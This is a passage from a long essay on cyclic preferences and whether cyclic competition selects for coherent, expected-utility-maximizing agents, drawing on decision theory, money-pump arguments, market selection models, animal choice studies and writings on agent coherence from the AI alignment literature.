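Now suppose there is no opponent and you are paid a dollar for each point you roll. On average, C pays the most, B and D tie for second, and A pays the least. The same dice no longer form a loop. If you dislike risk, you will put B ahead of D because B always pays $3, but you will still have a ranking.

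Being paid for winning does not by itself make your preferences among the dice cyclic either. If your opponent picks one of the other three dice at random, C wins 52 percent of the time, B and D 50 percent, and A 48 percent. If your opponent sees your die first and picks the best one against it, each of the four wins only a third of the time, so you have no reason to prefer any of them.

The loop shows up in your choices only when the die you turn down goes to your opponent. You would then take A over B, B over C, C over D, and D over A. Bar-Hillel and Margalit (1988) analyse a game of this kind in *How vicious are cycles of intransitive choice?* and find the choices perfectly rational. Turning down B means playing against B, so in the first case you choose "A against B" because it wins two thirds of the time, and in the last you reject "A against D" because it wins only one third of the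 time.

### Three runners and a bettor

The usual objection to cyclic preferences is that a money pump can keep taking money from whoever has them through a series of trades that person finds acceptable. Bar-Hillel and Margalit test whether a cyclic contest makes its participants exploitable in this way by adapting an example that the statistician Colin Blyth published in 1972. Runner A beats runner B with probability 0.55, B beats C with probability 0.60, and C beats A with probability 0.65. A bettor wins a fixed prize if the chosen runner wins a two-person race.

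Suppose A is racing B and the bettor has backed A. A bookmaker who has noticed the loop offers to switch the bet to C for a small fee, since C usually beats A, but the bettor refuses because C isn't in the race.

The bookmaker could instead offer to change the race, so that C runs against A and the bettor backs C. This is worth paying for. If the prize is $100, it raises the bettor's expected winnings from $55 to $65:

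| Bet | Chance of winning | Expected winnings |
|---|---|---|
| C against A | 0.65 | $65 |
| B against C | 0.60 | $60 |
| A against B | 0.55 | $55 |

The bettor might pay up to $10 for the change, or up to $5 to move to the middle bet and up to $5 more to move to the top one. After that, no offer is attractive, because going back to A against B would mean giving up a 65 percent chance for a 55 percent one. Although the runners form a loop, the bets form a ranking, so the bookmaker cannot sell the same improvement twice and there is no money pump.

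It is therefore a mistake to say that C is "a better bet than A" without naming the race. This would be true even if the runners didn't form a loop. Bar-Hillel and Margalit give another of Blyth's examples, in which three runners finish in one of three orders:

| Chance | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | A | B | C |
| 35% | B | A | C |
| 40% | C | A | B |

A finishes ahead of B 65 percent of the time and ahead of C 60 percent of the time, and B finishes ahead of C 60 percent of the time. Head to head, A ranks first, B second and C third. But in a race among all three, C is the most likely winner and A the least likely. A bettor who backs A against C and then switches to C when B joins the race is betting on the most likely winner both times, so the switch doesn't reflect a change of mind.

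The loop does matter to whoever schedules the races. In a knockout tournament among the looped runners, two race first and the winner meets the third. If results are independent, C wins 54 percent of the time when it sits out the first race and 26 percent of the time when it doesn't. The organizers can therefore influence who wins, whatever the bettors' preferences are.

### When preferences really are cyclic

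*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) opens with someone who does have cyclic preferences. In 1955, a job candidate has an offer of a full professorship at $5,000. The candidate prefers this to an associate professorship at $5,500, because of the prestige, and prefers that to an assistant professorship at $6,000 for the same reason. But the candidate also prefers the assistant professorship to the full one, because the extra $1,000 outweighs the prestige. The dean charges $20 for each swap, so after three swaps the candidate has the original offer again and is $60 poorer.

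The dean can go round the circle of contracts because each contract stays the same whatever the candidate gives up for it. In the runners example, switching to C is worth something only if the race also changes.

One familiar objection is that a candidate who saw all the offers coming would take the first swap and then stop. Gustafsson answers with a different series of offers, which the candidate knows in advance:

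1. Pay $20 to keep the full professorship, and the talks end.
2. If not, take the associate professorship, and the talks end.
3. If not, choose between the assistant professorship and the full one.

The candidate reasons backwards. At the last step they would take the assistant professorship. They prefer the associate professorship to that, so they would accept it at the second step. They would rather pay $20 for the full professorship than have the associate one, so they pay at the first step. They could have kept the same contract for free by refusing every offer.

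The bettor would lose nothing to the same scheme. The bettor could pay to keep A against B, then to take B against C, then to take C against A. The bettor would refuse the first two offers and accept the third, getting the best bet for free.

Whether dice lead to cyclic preferences therefore depends on what the agent wants from them. Gustafsson mentions someone who prefers whichever die is more likely to roll higher. If this person owns Efron's die B, gets a dollar per point and still uses that rule, they will pay 10 cents each time to swap B for A, A for D, D for C, and C for B, ending up with the original die and 40 cents less. This loss is avoidable, since an owner who ranks the dice by average payout would swap B for C and keep it.

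### Is it ever reasonable to choose in a circle?

Blyth thought cyclic preferences could be reasonable. Suppose a café serves apple, blueberry and cherry pie, and the pies vary from day to day. Apple is tastier than blueberry on most days, blueberry than cherry on most days, and cherry than apple on most days. Blyth asked why someone shouldn't prefer apple to blueberry, blueberry to cherry, and cherry to apple, since in each case the preferred pie will probably be more satisfying.

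The statistician John Pratt disagreed with Blyth and thought the pies only showed a weakness in the rule for choosing. If a plausible rule conflicts with the axiom of transitivity, we can reject the rule instead of the axiom.

Bar-Hillel and Margalit side with Blyth in principle, because they think people have a right to pursue whatever goal they like. But they doubt that anyone chooses pie this way. A bettor's prize depends only on who wins, while a diner's pleasure depends mainly on the pie they eat. Most people would choose a delicious pie that isn't the best on the tray over a horrible one that is.

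Pratt seems to have the stronger argument about this example. A rule that counts only how often one option comes out ahead ignores the size of the difference. It would favour a pie that tastes very slightly better nine days out of ten and makes the diner ill on the tenth. Such a rule is reasonable in a race with a fixed prize, where the margin doesn't matter, but not for choosing what to eat.

Regret gives Blyth's side a stronger case. Bar-Hillel and Margalit describe three gambles whose payoffs depend on which of three equally likely things happens:

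| Gamble | First state | Second state | Third state |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $200 | $300 |
| B | $300 | $100 | $200 |
| C | $200 | $300 | $100 |

A, B and C each pay $100, $200 or $300 with equal probability, so expected utility theory treats them as equally good. But A pays $100 more than B in two of the three states and $200 less in the third. Someone who gets more joy from two chances to be $100 ahead than pain from one chance to be $200 behind will choose A over B, and for the same reason B over C and C over A.

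The loop has the same form as the voting paradox, with the three states in place of three voters. Each state gives a ranking of the gambles by payoff, and each gamble beats the next in two of the three states. *The voting paradox … with a single voter?* (Butler and Blavatskyy, 2019) argues that a single person weighing risky options can run into the paradox this way, and that the resulting cyclic choices can be justified.

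Bar-Hillel and Margalit say that choices like these can't be turned into a money pump either, but this is less convincing than it was for the runners. The gambler can swap A for C, C for B and B for A before anyone learns which state has occurred, paying a little each time. To avoid this, the gambler has to compare each gamble with both of the others. Each one pays the most in one state, the middle amount in another and the least in the third, so this comparison gives no reason to pay for a swap. A gambler whose regret is only about the most recent gamble given up can still be exploited.

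It is also uncertain whether many people choose this way. Poddiakov describes a 2018 experiment in which Butler and Ganna Pogrebna offered people lotteries that beat each other in a circle and reported predictable cyclic preferences. The psychologist Michael Birnbaum reanalysed the data and argued that a sceptic could still doubt that people had really violated transitivity. People sometimes choose differently when they face the same pair twice, and a few such slips can produce a cycle by chance.

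Anand rejected the money pump on more general grounds. According to Veit, critics object that it assumes people keep the same preferences for life, which rationality does not require. A candidate who noticed the dean's scheme could change their mind. Gustafsson replies that if you have to give up your cyclic preferences to avoid exploitation, the argument against them has succeeded.

### How finely to describe an option

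The philosopher John Broome considers cyclic preferences a logical mistake. According to Veit, Anand replies that the apparent mistake comes from assuming that preferences between two options can't depend on what else is available. One way to defend transitivity against this reply is to count the same item, such as a pie, as a different option when the alternative is different.

For example, someone who regrets missed pies prefers "apple, having turned down blueberry" to "blueberry, having turned down apple", rather than plain apple to plain blueberry. When the choice is between apple and cherry, they prefer "cherry, having turned down apple" to "apple, having turned down cherry". The three choices now involve six options instead of three, and each option appears in only one choice, so the choices can't form a loop.

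This rescue may protect the axiom only by leaving it unable to rule anything out. Gustafsson points out that if we can divide options as finely as we like, no sequence of choices could violate the axiom, because a finer description would always remove the violation. The job candidate, for example, could say that the full professorship before the swaps and the full professorship after them are different things.

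Broome's solution is to treat two outcomes as distinct only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. Gustafsson instead proposes treating outcomes as the same only if rationality requires indifference between them. The two tests give different results if some outcomes are so unlike each other that a rational person must neither prefer one nor be indifferent. Broome's test would count them as the same outcome, which seems wrong.

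Either test gives the axiom some content again, but makes it harder to apply. Poddiakov quotes an interview in which three psychologists say that the content of A, B and C does not matter to the axiom. Under Broome's test it does matter, because we have to decide which differences are worth caring about before we can tell whether anyone has violated transitivity. This is easy for the runners, because "C against A" and "C against B" offer different chances of a prize, and nobody thinks a bettor must be indifferent between them. It is harder for the regretful gambler, because people disagree about whether regret over a missed gamble is reasonable. That disagreement is most of what remains in dispute once we stop confusing beating with preferring.

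As an alternative, Bar-Hillel and Margalit suggest that only choices are ever cyclic, never the preferences behind them. They admit that this would be difficult to establish, since they can find out what someone prefers only from what that person chooses.

### Cyclic contests and coherent players

We can't conclude from a cyclic contest that its players are incoherent. The students in Cason and colleagues' experiment kept cycling, but their goal throughout was to earn points. Male side-blotched lizards don't choose their throat colour at all, so we can't infer any lizard's preferences from a loop among the colours. (Whether animals that do choose should choose transitively is a separate question, and Veit describes a foraging model in which the fittest animals don't.) To show that a player has cyclic preferences, we would have to find a loop in their choices while their beliefs, opponents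 and stakes stayed the same.

Cyclic choices can also arise without a contest. Suppose an employer picks the more intelligent of two job applicants, but treats IQ scores less than three points apart as equal and then picks the more experienced. One applicant has a score of 115 and seven years' experience, another 117 and three years', and another 119 and none. The employer picks the first over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first. In 1954 Kenneth May asked 62 college students to choose between imaginary marriage partners who differed in intelligence, looks and wealth. As Bar-Hillel and Margalit report, 17 of the students made cyclic choices, and all 17 cycles ran in the same direction. If the cycles had come from careless answers, we would expect about half to run each way.

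The opposite mistake is to assume that a contest must have a best strategy because its players are coherent. A coherent player can rank strategies against a given opponent, but the ranking may change with the opponent, and the axioms of rational choice don't guarantee that one strategy comes first in every ranking. Poddiakov describes a teacher named Howard who had students bet money on a set of dice that beat each other in a circle. The students tried to find the best die, and Howard wrote that they were chasing "swamp gas". Their preference for winning was coherent, but they wrongly assumed that the dice must have a consistent order too.

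## Whether cyclic competition selects for coherent agents

Players in a cyclic contest can be coherent, in the sense of maximizing expected utility. Some writers go further and argue that competition makes agents coherent over time. Their argument has four premises:

1. Rivals can exploit incoherent agents.
2. Adaptive adversaries find the exploits.
3. Exploited agents lose ground.
4. Repairs accumulate, so later agents have fewer weaknesses than earlier ones.

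If all four are true, competition should converge on coherent agents. *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, an article on the reference site Arbital, argues more broadly that any strong and general process of improvement, including natural selection, training and an agent's own reflection, will remove behaviour that is clearly worse than some easily available alternative. We should then be unable to predict any specific incoherence in an advanced agent.

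*Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) lists three routes to coherence. Agents may reform themselves, the processes that create them may favour coherence, or coherent agents may outcompete incoherent ones. The forum post *Agency and Coherence* focuses on the third. It describes hypothetical replicators with random reflexes, some of which keep undoing their own work. In a lifeless environment, these replicators fall into traps only by chance. Once coherent replicators are common, they exploit the incoherent ones, so selection against incoherence gets stronger.

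### Can rivals exploit every incoherent agent?

Cyclic preferences are one kind of incoherence. Arbital describes another, the Allais paradox. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90 percent chance of $5 million, but most also prefer a 9 percent chance of $5 million to a 10 percent chance of $1 million. Each gamble in the second pair is equivalent to a 10 percent chance of playing the gamble with the same prize in the first pair, so nobody who maximizes expected utility would make both choices.

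A rival can exploit someone who prefers a 9 percent chance of $5 million to a 10 percent chance of $1 million, but prefers a certain $1 million to a 90 percent chance of $5 million. The person starts with the 10 percent chance of $1 million and pays a penny to switch to the 9 percent chance of $5 million. The rival then rolls a ten-sided die, and nine times in ten the person gets nothing. The tenth time, the person has a 90 percent chance of $5 million and pays another penny to switch back to the $1 million, which is now certain. They end up two cents poorer than if they had kept the original gamble.

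Writers often cite theorems from decision theory to support the first premise, but critics object that the theorems don't prove it. The best-known one, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, states that an agent can be represented as maximizing expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms, including transitivity. The theorem isn't about exploitation, so showing that agents who violate the axioms can be exploited requires a money pump against violations of each one, and money pumps rely on assumptions about how the agent will behave.

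The critics focus on the completeness axiom, which requires an agent to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. Suppose someone has no preference between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album, and still has none when a dollar is added to the egg. They aren't indifferent, because the extra dollar would then make them prefer the egg. Lacking a preference, they might trade the egg and the dollar for the album, then trade the album for the egg alone, and end up a dollar poorer.

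Agents can avoid this kind of money pump by never choosing anything worse than an option they have already turned down. If they know which trades are coming and can reason backwards from the last one, this rule protects them from every such pump without ever requiring them to act against their preferences. Such agents are unexploitable but can't be represented as maximizing expected utility.

Defenders reply that this agent is almost an expected-utility maximizer. That may be true if its preferences have a single gap, but an agent with many gaps could behave quite differently. Competition might therefore eliminate wasteful trades without making agents fully coherent.

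Some simple rules are also hard to exploit. In *Unbeatable imitation*, Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2012) study a player who copies the opponent's move whenever it did better than their own. This player has no beliefs about the opponent and doesn't try to maximize anything. Duersch and colleagues prove that in symmetric two-player games, an opponent can use the imitator as a money pump if and only if the relative payoffs are of the rock-paper-scissors kind.

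In the "ladder" from the first section, a beats b by 4, b beats c by 4 and a beats c by 5. An imitator who starts with c loses 4 points to b and copies it, then loses 4 to a and copies that. Nothing beats a, so the imitator never loses again. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent can beat the imitator every round by playing paper against rock, then scissors against paper, then rock against scissors. Imitators can therefore lose much more in cyclic contests than in contests with a clear ranking, which supports the argument that cyclic contests select for something better than imitation.

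### Do exploiters profit?

Researchers trained exploiters against the Go program KataGo and showed that adversaries with enough computing power can find weaknesses in a very strong player. But finding a weakness does not guarantee a profit from it. *Safety in Markets* (Laibson and Yariv, 2007) shows that competitive markets protect many consumers whom a monopolist could exploit.

The job candidate with cyclic preferences illustrates the idea. One dean could charge $20 for each swap of contracts, but a rival dean could offer the same swap for $10, and further competition would push the fee towards the cost of the paperwork. The candidate would still go round in circles but would lose very little. (Laibson and Yariv assume that the value of consumption at one time doesn't depend on consumption at other times, so their theorem may not cover the candidate.)

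Competition among exploiters is a problem for the claim in *Agency and Coherence* that selection for coherence gets stronger as coherent agents become common. More exploiters will find more weaknesses, but they may also compete away the profit from each one, so an incoherent agent might lose more to a single exploiter than to a hundred.

### Do markets select for coherence?

Economists have studied the third premise most closely in markets. Armen Alchian argued in 1950 that markets select firms that make profits, whatever their reasoning. In his account, firms need only outperform their rivals to survive, because "the award goes to the relatively fastest, even if all the competitors loaf". Others later argued that markets also favour investors with accurate beliefs.

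In *The Market Organism*, Blume and Easley (2006) illustrate this with a market in which either A or B happens in each period. One security pays out if A happens and the other if B happens. Each trader saves a fixed fraction of their wealth and divides the savings between the two securities in proportion to the probabilities they give A and B. When A happens, the ratio of one trader's wealth to another's is multiplied by the ratio of the probabilities they gave A, and likewise for B.

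Suppose A and B are equally likely, and one trader knows this while another thinks A has a 60 percent chance. The accurate trader's relative wealth is multiplied by 0.5/0.6 when A happens and by 0.5/0.4 when B happens. If each happens once, it grows by about 4 percent over the two periods, so on average it doubles roughly every 34 periods. A statistician who treated the two beliefs as rival hypotheses would update the odds between them by the same factors. The market as a whole therefore updates by Bayes' rule, although neither trader's beliefs change.

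Patience matters as well as accuracy. Blume and Easley define a survival index for each trader:

s = log β − I

β is the trader's discount factor. More patient traders have a higher β, and in this example it equals the fraction of wealth saved. The term I is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the trader's beliefs from the truth, about 0.020 for the trader whose belief is 60 percent. Any trader whose index is below the highest in the market eventually vanishes. If the accurate trader saves 95 percent of their wealth and the mistaken one saves 98 percent, their indices are −0.051 and −0.041, so the mistaken trader eventually takes over the market.

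Both traders maximize expected utility, so both are coherent, yet one vanishes. This market selects for accuracy and patience among coherent traders, so we can't infer from it whether markets favour coherent traders over incoherent ones.

Selection doesn't always favour accuracy either. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, and Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, found that it does if traders are equally patient and markets are complete, meaning that traders can buy and sell claims on every possible event. In incomplete markets, accurate traders can lose out. For example, if overoptimistic traders push up the price of an asset, accurate traders may decide to save less and spend more now, which is right by their own standards but loses them their share of the wealth.

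*Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) also describes models that compare rules for saving and investing. In these models, the market favours the rule under which a trader's share of wealth is expected to grow fastest. Traders whose rules are rational but do not maximize this growth can lose all their wealth to traders whose rules are irrational. This is stronger evidence against the third premise, because the coherent traders can be the ones who disappear.

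Selecting the most accurate trader can make prices less accurate. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* points out that this selection removes the benefit of averaging opposite errors. Suppose outcomes A and B each have a 50 percent chance. One trader thinks A has a 42 percent chance, and another, equally wealthy and patient, thinks it has a 60 percent chance. Their average of 51 percent is nearly right. But the first trader is closer to the truth and eventually holds all the wealth, so the price settles at 42 percent.

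### Do repairs accumulate?

Whether the fourth premise holds in a cyclic contest depends on the repair. An agent that stops paying for circular trades is safer from every exploiter and no weaker against anyone else, so this repair could last even if tactics keep cycling. A defence against one opponent's tactics is easier to lose. For instance, the yeast in Buskirk and colleagues' experiment lost its immunity to a toxin after its competitors stopped making that toxin.

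A useful repair may also disappear if it costs something to maintain. Suppose that checking for exploiters costs an agent one point per encounter, while meeting an exploiter unprepared costs 20 points. Checking pays only if exploiters make up more than 5 percent of encounters. This can produce a loop:

- When exploiters are common, agents that check do better and spread.
- Exploiters run out of victims and become rare.
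- Agents that don't check save the cost and spread.
- Exploiters return.

This resembles the loop among *E. coli* strains, in which resistance is a disadvantage once the toxin is gone. The population might cycle or settle on a mixture, but incoherent agents would survive either way.

Both Arbital and Grace allow that becoming coherent can take effort. Arbital expects agents to remove an incoherence only if doing so takes little effort, and accepts that harmless incoherence may remain. Grace thinks there is real pressure towards coherence but doesn't know how strong it is, and notes that humans still make incoherent choices after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution.

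Similar problems arise among firms that reinvest their profits. Blume and Easley found in earlier work that capital moving between firms changes prices and the ranking of firms by profitability. Only firms that maximize profits can persist in a steady state, but the economy may never reach one, and inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones.

### The unexploitable mixer

Defenders can reply that even a cyclic contest has a safe strategy. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies, each player has a mixed strategy that guarantees at least a certain average payoff, even if the opponent knows the mix. In rock-paper-scissors, players who throw each shape a third of the time can't lose on average. This strategy has no weakness left to fix, so players who keep fixing their weaknesses could eventually all adopt it.

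Cycling doesn't show that any competitor is incoherent, since each may be making the best choice given its beliefs.

This is a good reply, but natural selection need not favour the safe strategy. Let a win pay a, a loss −b and a tie 0, with a and b positive, as in the earlier section on rock-paper-scissors. Suppose some members of a population mix equally while the others always throw one shape. Let x, y and z be the effective shares of rock, paper and scissors, counting the mixers' throws too. A mixer's payoff is the average of the payoffs to the three shapes:

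⅓[(az − by) + (ax − bz) + (ay − bx)] = (a − b)/3

The population's average payoff is (a − b)S, where S = xy + yz + zx. The mixer's advantage over the average is therefore

(a − b)(⅓ − S)

The algebra in the earlier section also shows that S is ⅓ when the effective shares are equal and smaller otherwise. The sign of a − b therefore determines what happens when the shares are unequal.

| Payoffs | Mixers' share when the three shapes are unequal |
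|---|---|
| a > b | Grows |
| a = b | Stays the same |
| a < b | Shrinks |

For example, suppose the effective shares are half rock, a quarter paper and a quarter scissors, so S is 0.3125. If a win scores 2 and a loss scores −1, mixers average 0.333 and the population averages 0.3125. If a win scores 1 and a loss scores −2, mixers average −0.333 and the population averages −0.3125. In the second case, a tie is better than an even chance of winning or losing. Mixers tie a third of the time, and the population ties more often than that when one shape is common, so it does better.

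Von Neumann's guarantee applies to zero-sum games, which here means a = b. Selection is neutral in exactly that case, because the average member of the population is as safe as a mixer when every win for one member is an equal loss for another.

Mixers may gain little even when a > b. Their payoff is the average of the payoffs to the three pure types, so the ratio of their share to the geometric mean of the pure types' shares never changes. Suppose a population starts with 10 percent mixers, 60 percent rock players, 15 percent paper players and 15 percent scissors players. By the time the three shapes are equally common, mixers make up only about 12 percent of the population. They then get the same payoff as everyone else, so they stop spreading.

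The population as a whole then plays the equilibrium, even though most members always throw the same shape. An opponent who meets members at random can't exploit this, but one who recognizes individuals could beat every rock player. Selection for mixing should therefore be stronger when adversaries can study individuals, as goalkeepers can study penalty takers. The second premise holds only if adversaries can do this.

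### Selection for intransitive choice

Natural selection can even favour choices that look incoherent. In *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour*, McNamara, Trimmer and Houston (2014) modelled an animal that maximises its rate of food intake. They found that its best choices can form a loop, such as choosing A over B, B over C and C over A, because the foods on offer now help predict what will be available later.

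In a simplified version, the animal has 20 minutes to eat. A food that is missing at the start never appears.

| Food | Energy | Minutes to eat | Available later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | No |
| B | 8 | 5 | Yes |
| C | 18 | 10 | No |

- Offered A or B, the animal should choose B. It can eat B four times for 32 units of energy, while A gives only 20.
- Offered B or C, it should choose C. It can then eat B twice, for a total of 34 units.
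- Offered A or C, it should choose A. It would get only 18 units from C, with nothing to eat afterwards.

The animal chooses B over A, C over B, and A over C. When B is also available, it chooses C over A, so adding B reverses its choice between A and C even though B isn't its first choice. In an earlier model, Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007, *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization*) found intransitive choices for the related reason that an unchosen option can insure against bad luck.

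The economist Herbert Gintis told Nature News, in *Why 'irrational' choices can be rational* (2014), that the 2014 results were not anomalous, because the animal has more than three options. "C, then B twice" is a different meal from "C, then nothing". The possible meals give 34, 32, 20 and 18 units, so they can be ranked in the ordinary way. Gintis's reply is convincing. Although selection in this model favours intransitive choices among the foods, the animal's preferences among whole meals are not cyclic.

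The evidence from animals is mixed. Nature News reports that honeybees, gray jays and hummingbirds sometimes change their choice between two options when a third is added. Tanya Latty, who found similar behaviour in a slime mould, suggests that some animals evolved to encounter foods one at a time, so experiments that offer several at once may be misleading. *Factors Modulating the Occurrence of the Selective-Value Effect in Tufted Capuchin Monkeys* (2025) concludes that seemingly irrational choices may be adaptive and that natural selection does not work by principles of coherence.

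But Arbuthnott, Fedina and colleagues (2017), in *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive*, found that male fruit flies ranked females from ten inbred lines consistently, and that their choices helped them have more offspring. If a coin flip had decided each of the 45 pairs of lines, a fully consistent ranking would have come up about once in ten million trials.

Consistent choices between pairs are not enough to show that an animal maximizes utility. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods as if maximizing economic utility* used a stricter test that also accounts for how much of each food is available, and the worms passed it.

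Selection can therefore produce consistent choices even in very simple animals. This doesn't confirm the four-premise argument, because the flies could have become consistent without any adversary exploiting inconsistent ones. A male that picks more fertile females leaves more offspring, and any ranking by fertility is transitive.

### Fast learning, memory and generality

Cyclic competition may select for adaptability more directly than for coherence. Suppose a player's opponents all throw rock for ten rounds, then paper for ten, then scissors for ten, and then repeat the cycle. The player always chooses the best response to what the opponents threw some number of rounds earlier.

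| Delay in rounds | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 0 |
| 20 | −1 |

A learner with a delay of 20 rounds would do better to always throw rock, which averages zero. Fast learning helps only if it is fast compared with the cycle. It may also help less once it is common, because opponents who learn faster will change tactics sooner.

Memory is useful when old opponents return. A player who knows the order of the cycle can switch strategies at the right moment and win every round. In an arms race, old opponents don't come back, so remembering them is less useful. If new kinds of opponent keep appearing, a strategy that does fairly well against everyone may be better than one that relies on memory. In Core War, programs became more general as they faced more opponents, and their behaviour became somewhat more similar.

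These abilities are compatible with coherence but don't require it, and speed may sometimes matter more than coherence. A commenter on *Agency and Coherence* compares a coherent agent that needs one unit of time per step with an incoherent one that needs 0.99 units but makes a mistake in 1 percent of steps. If any mistake ruins the task, the faster agent has a 50.5 percent chance of completing 68 steps without one, so it wins more than half the time on tasks of up to that length. On longer tasks, the coherent agent is more likely to win. The commenter adds that this calculation no longer holds once a coherent agent can exploit the other's mistakes.

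Competition can also change which attitudes to risk survive. *Evolutionary selection pressures give rise to risky preferences in value-based decision-making* suggests that the best rule for an agent on its own may not be the best among many competitors, and that risky preferences can become competitive as selection gets stronger. An agent can maximize expected utility and still like or dislike risk, so this need not mean that selection favours incoherence.

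### Is a learner with changing tactics coherent?

A player who keeps changing tactics but always wants to win is coherent in the ordinary sense. Whether this supports the claim that competition selects for coherent agents depends on how much that claim predicts. Grace discusses the AI researcher Rohin Shah's objection that any behaviour maximizes some utility function. A creature that twitches on the ground could want to make exactly those twitches. If that counts as coherence, competition can't select for it, because every agent already has it.

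Grace replies that an agent's internal preferences matter too, and compares two couples in parked cars. One couple is happy to stay, while the other is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but the second couple has a reason to resolve its conflict and will probably drive off. Similarly, an agent with conflicting preferences has a reason to change even if an observer could explain its behaviour as coherent.

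*Contra “Strong Coherence”* argues against a much stronger claim, that intelligent agents will have one fixed goal in every situation. It suggests that humans and other animals have values that depend on context. Our learner may want to win at rock-paper-scissors but want something quite different elsewhere, so its cycling through tactics in one game is little evidence for the stronger claim.

Also, in many of these contests, the researchers set the goal. The Core War programs all seemed to be trying to survive because the researchers kept the ones that survived. Any fixed scoring rule could have this effect, whether or not the competition was cyclic.

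*Contra “Strong Coherence”* calls for tests of whether systems become more coherent with training, and for studies of game-playing programs such as AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, which plays the video game Dota 2. *Agency and Coherence* predicts that agents under attack from coherent rivals face more pressure to become coherent than agents that train alone.

Researchers could test this by training copies of one program, some alone, some against fixed opponents and some against exploiters that keep adapting. At regular intervals, they would offer every copy the same series of trades and count how often it paid to end up where it started. The copies facing adapting exploiters should lose less over time if repairs accumulate. If repairs are instead gained and lost in a cycle, those copies' losses should fall while exploiters are common and rise again once they no longer are.
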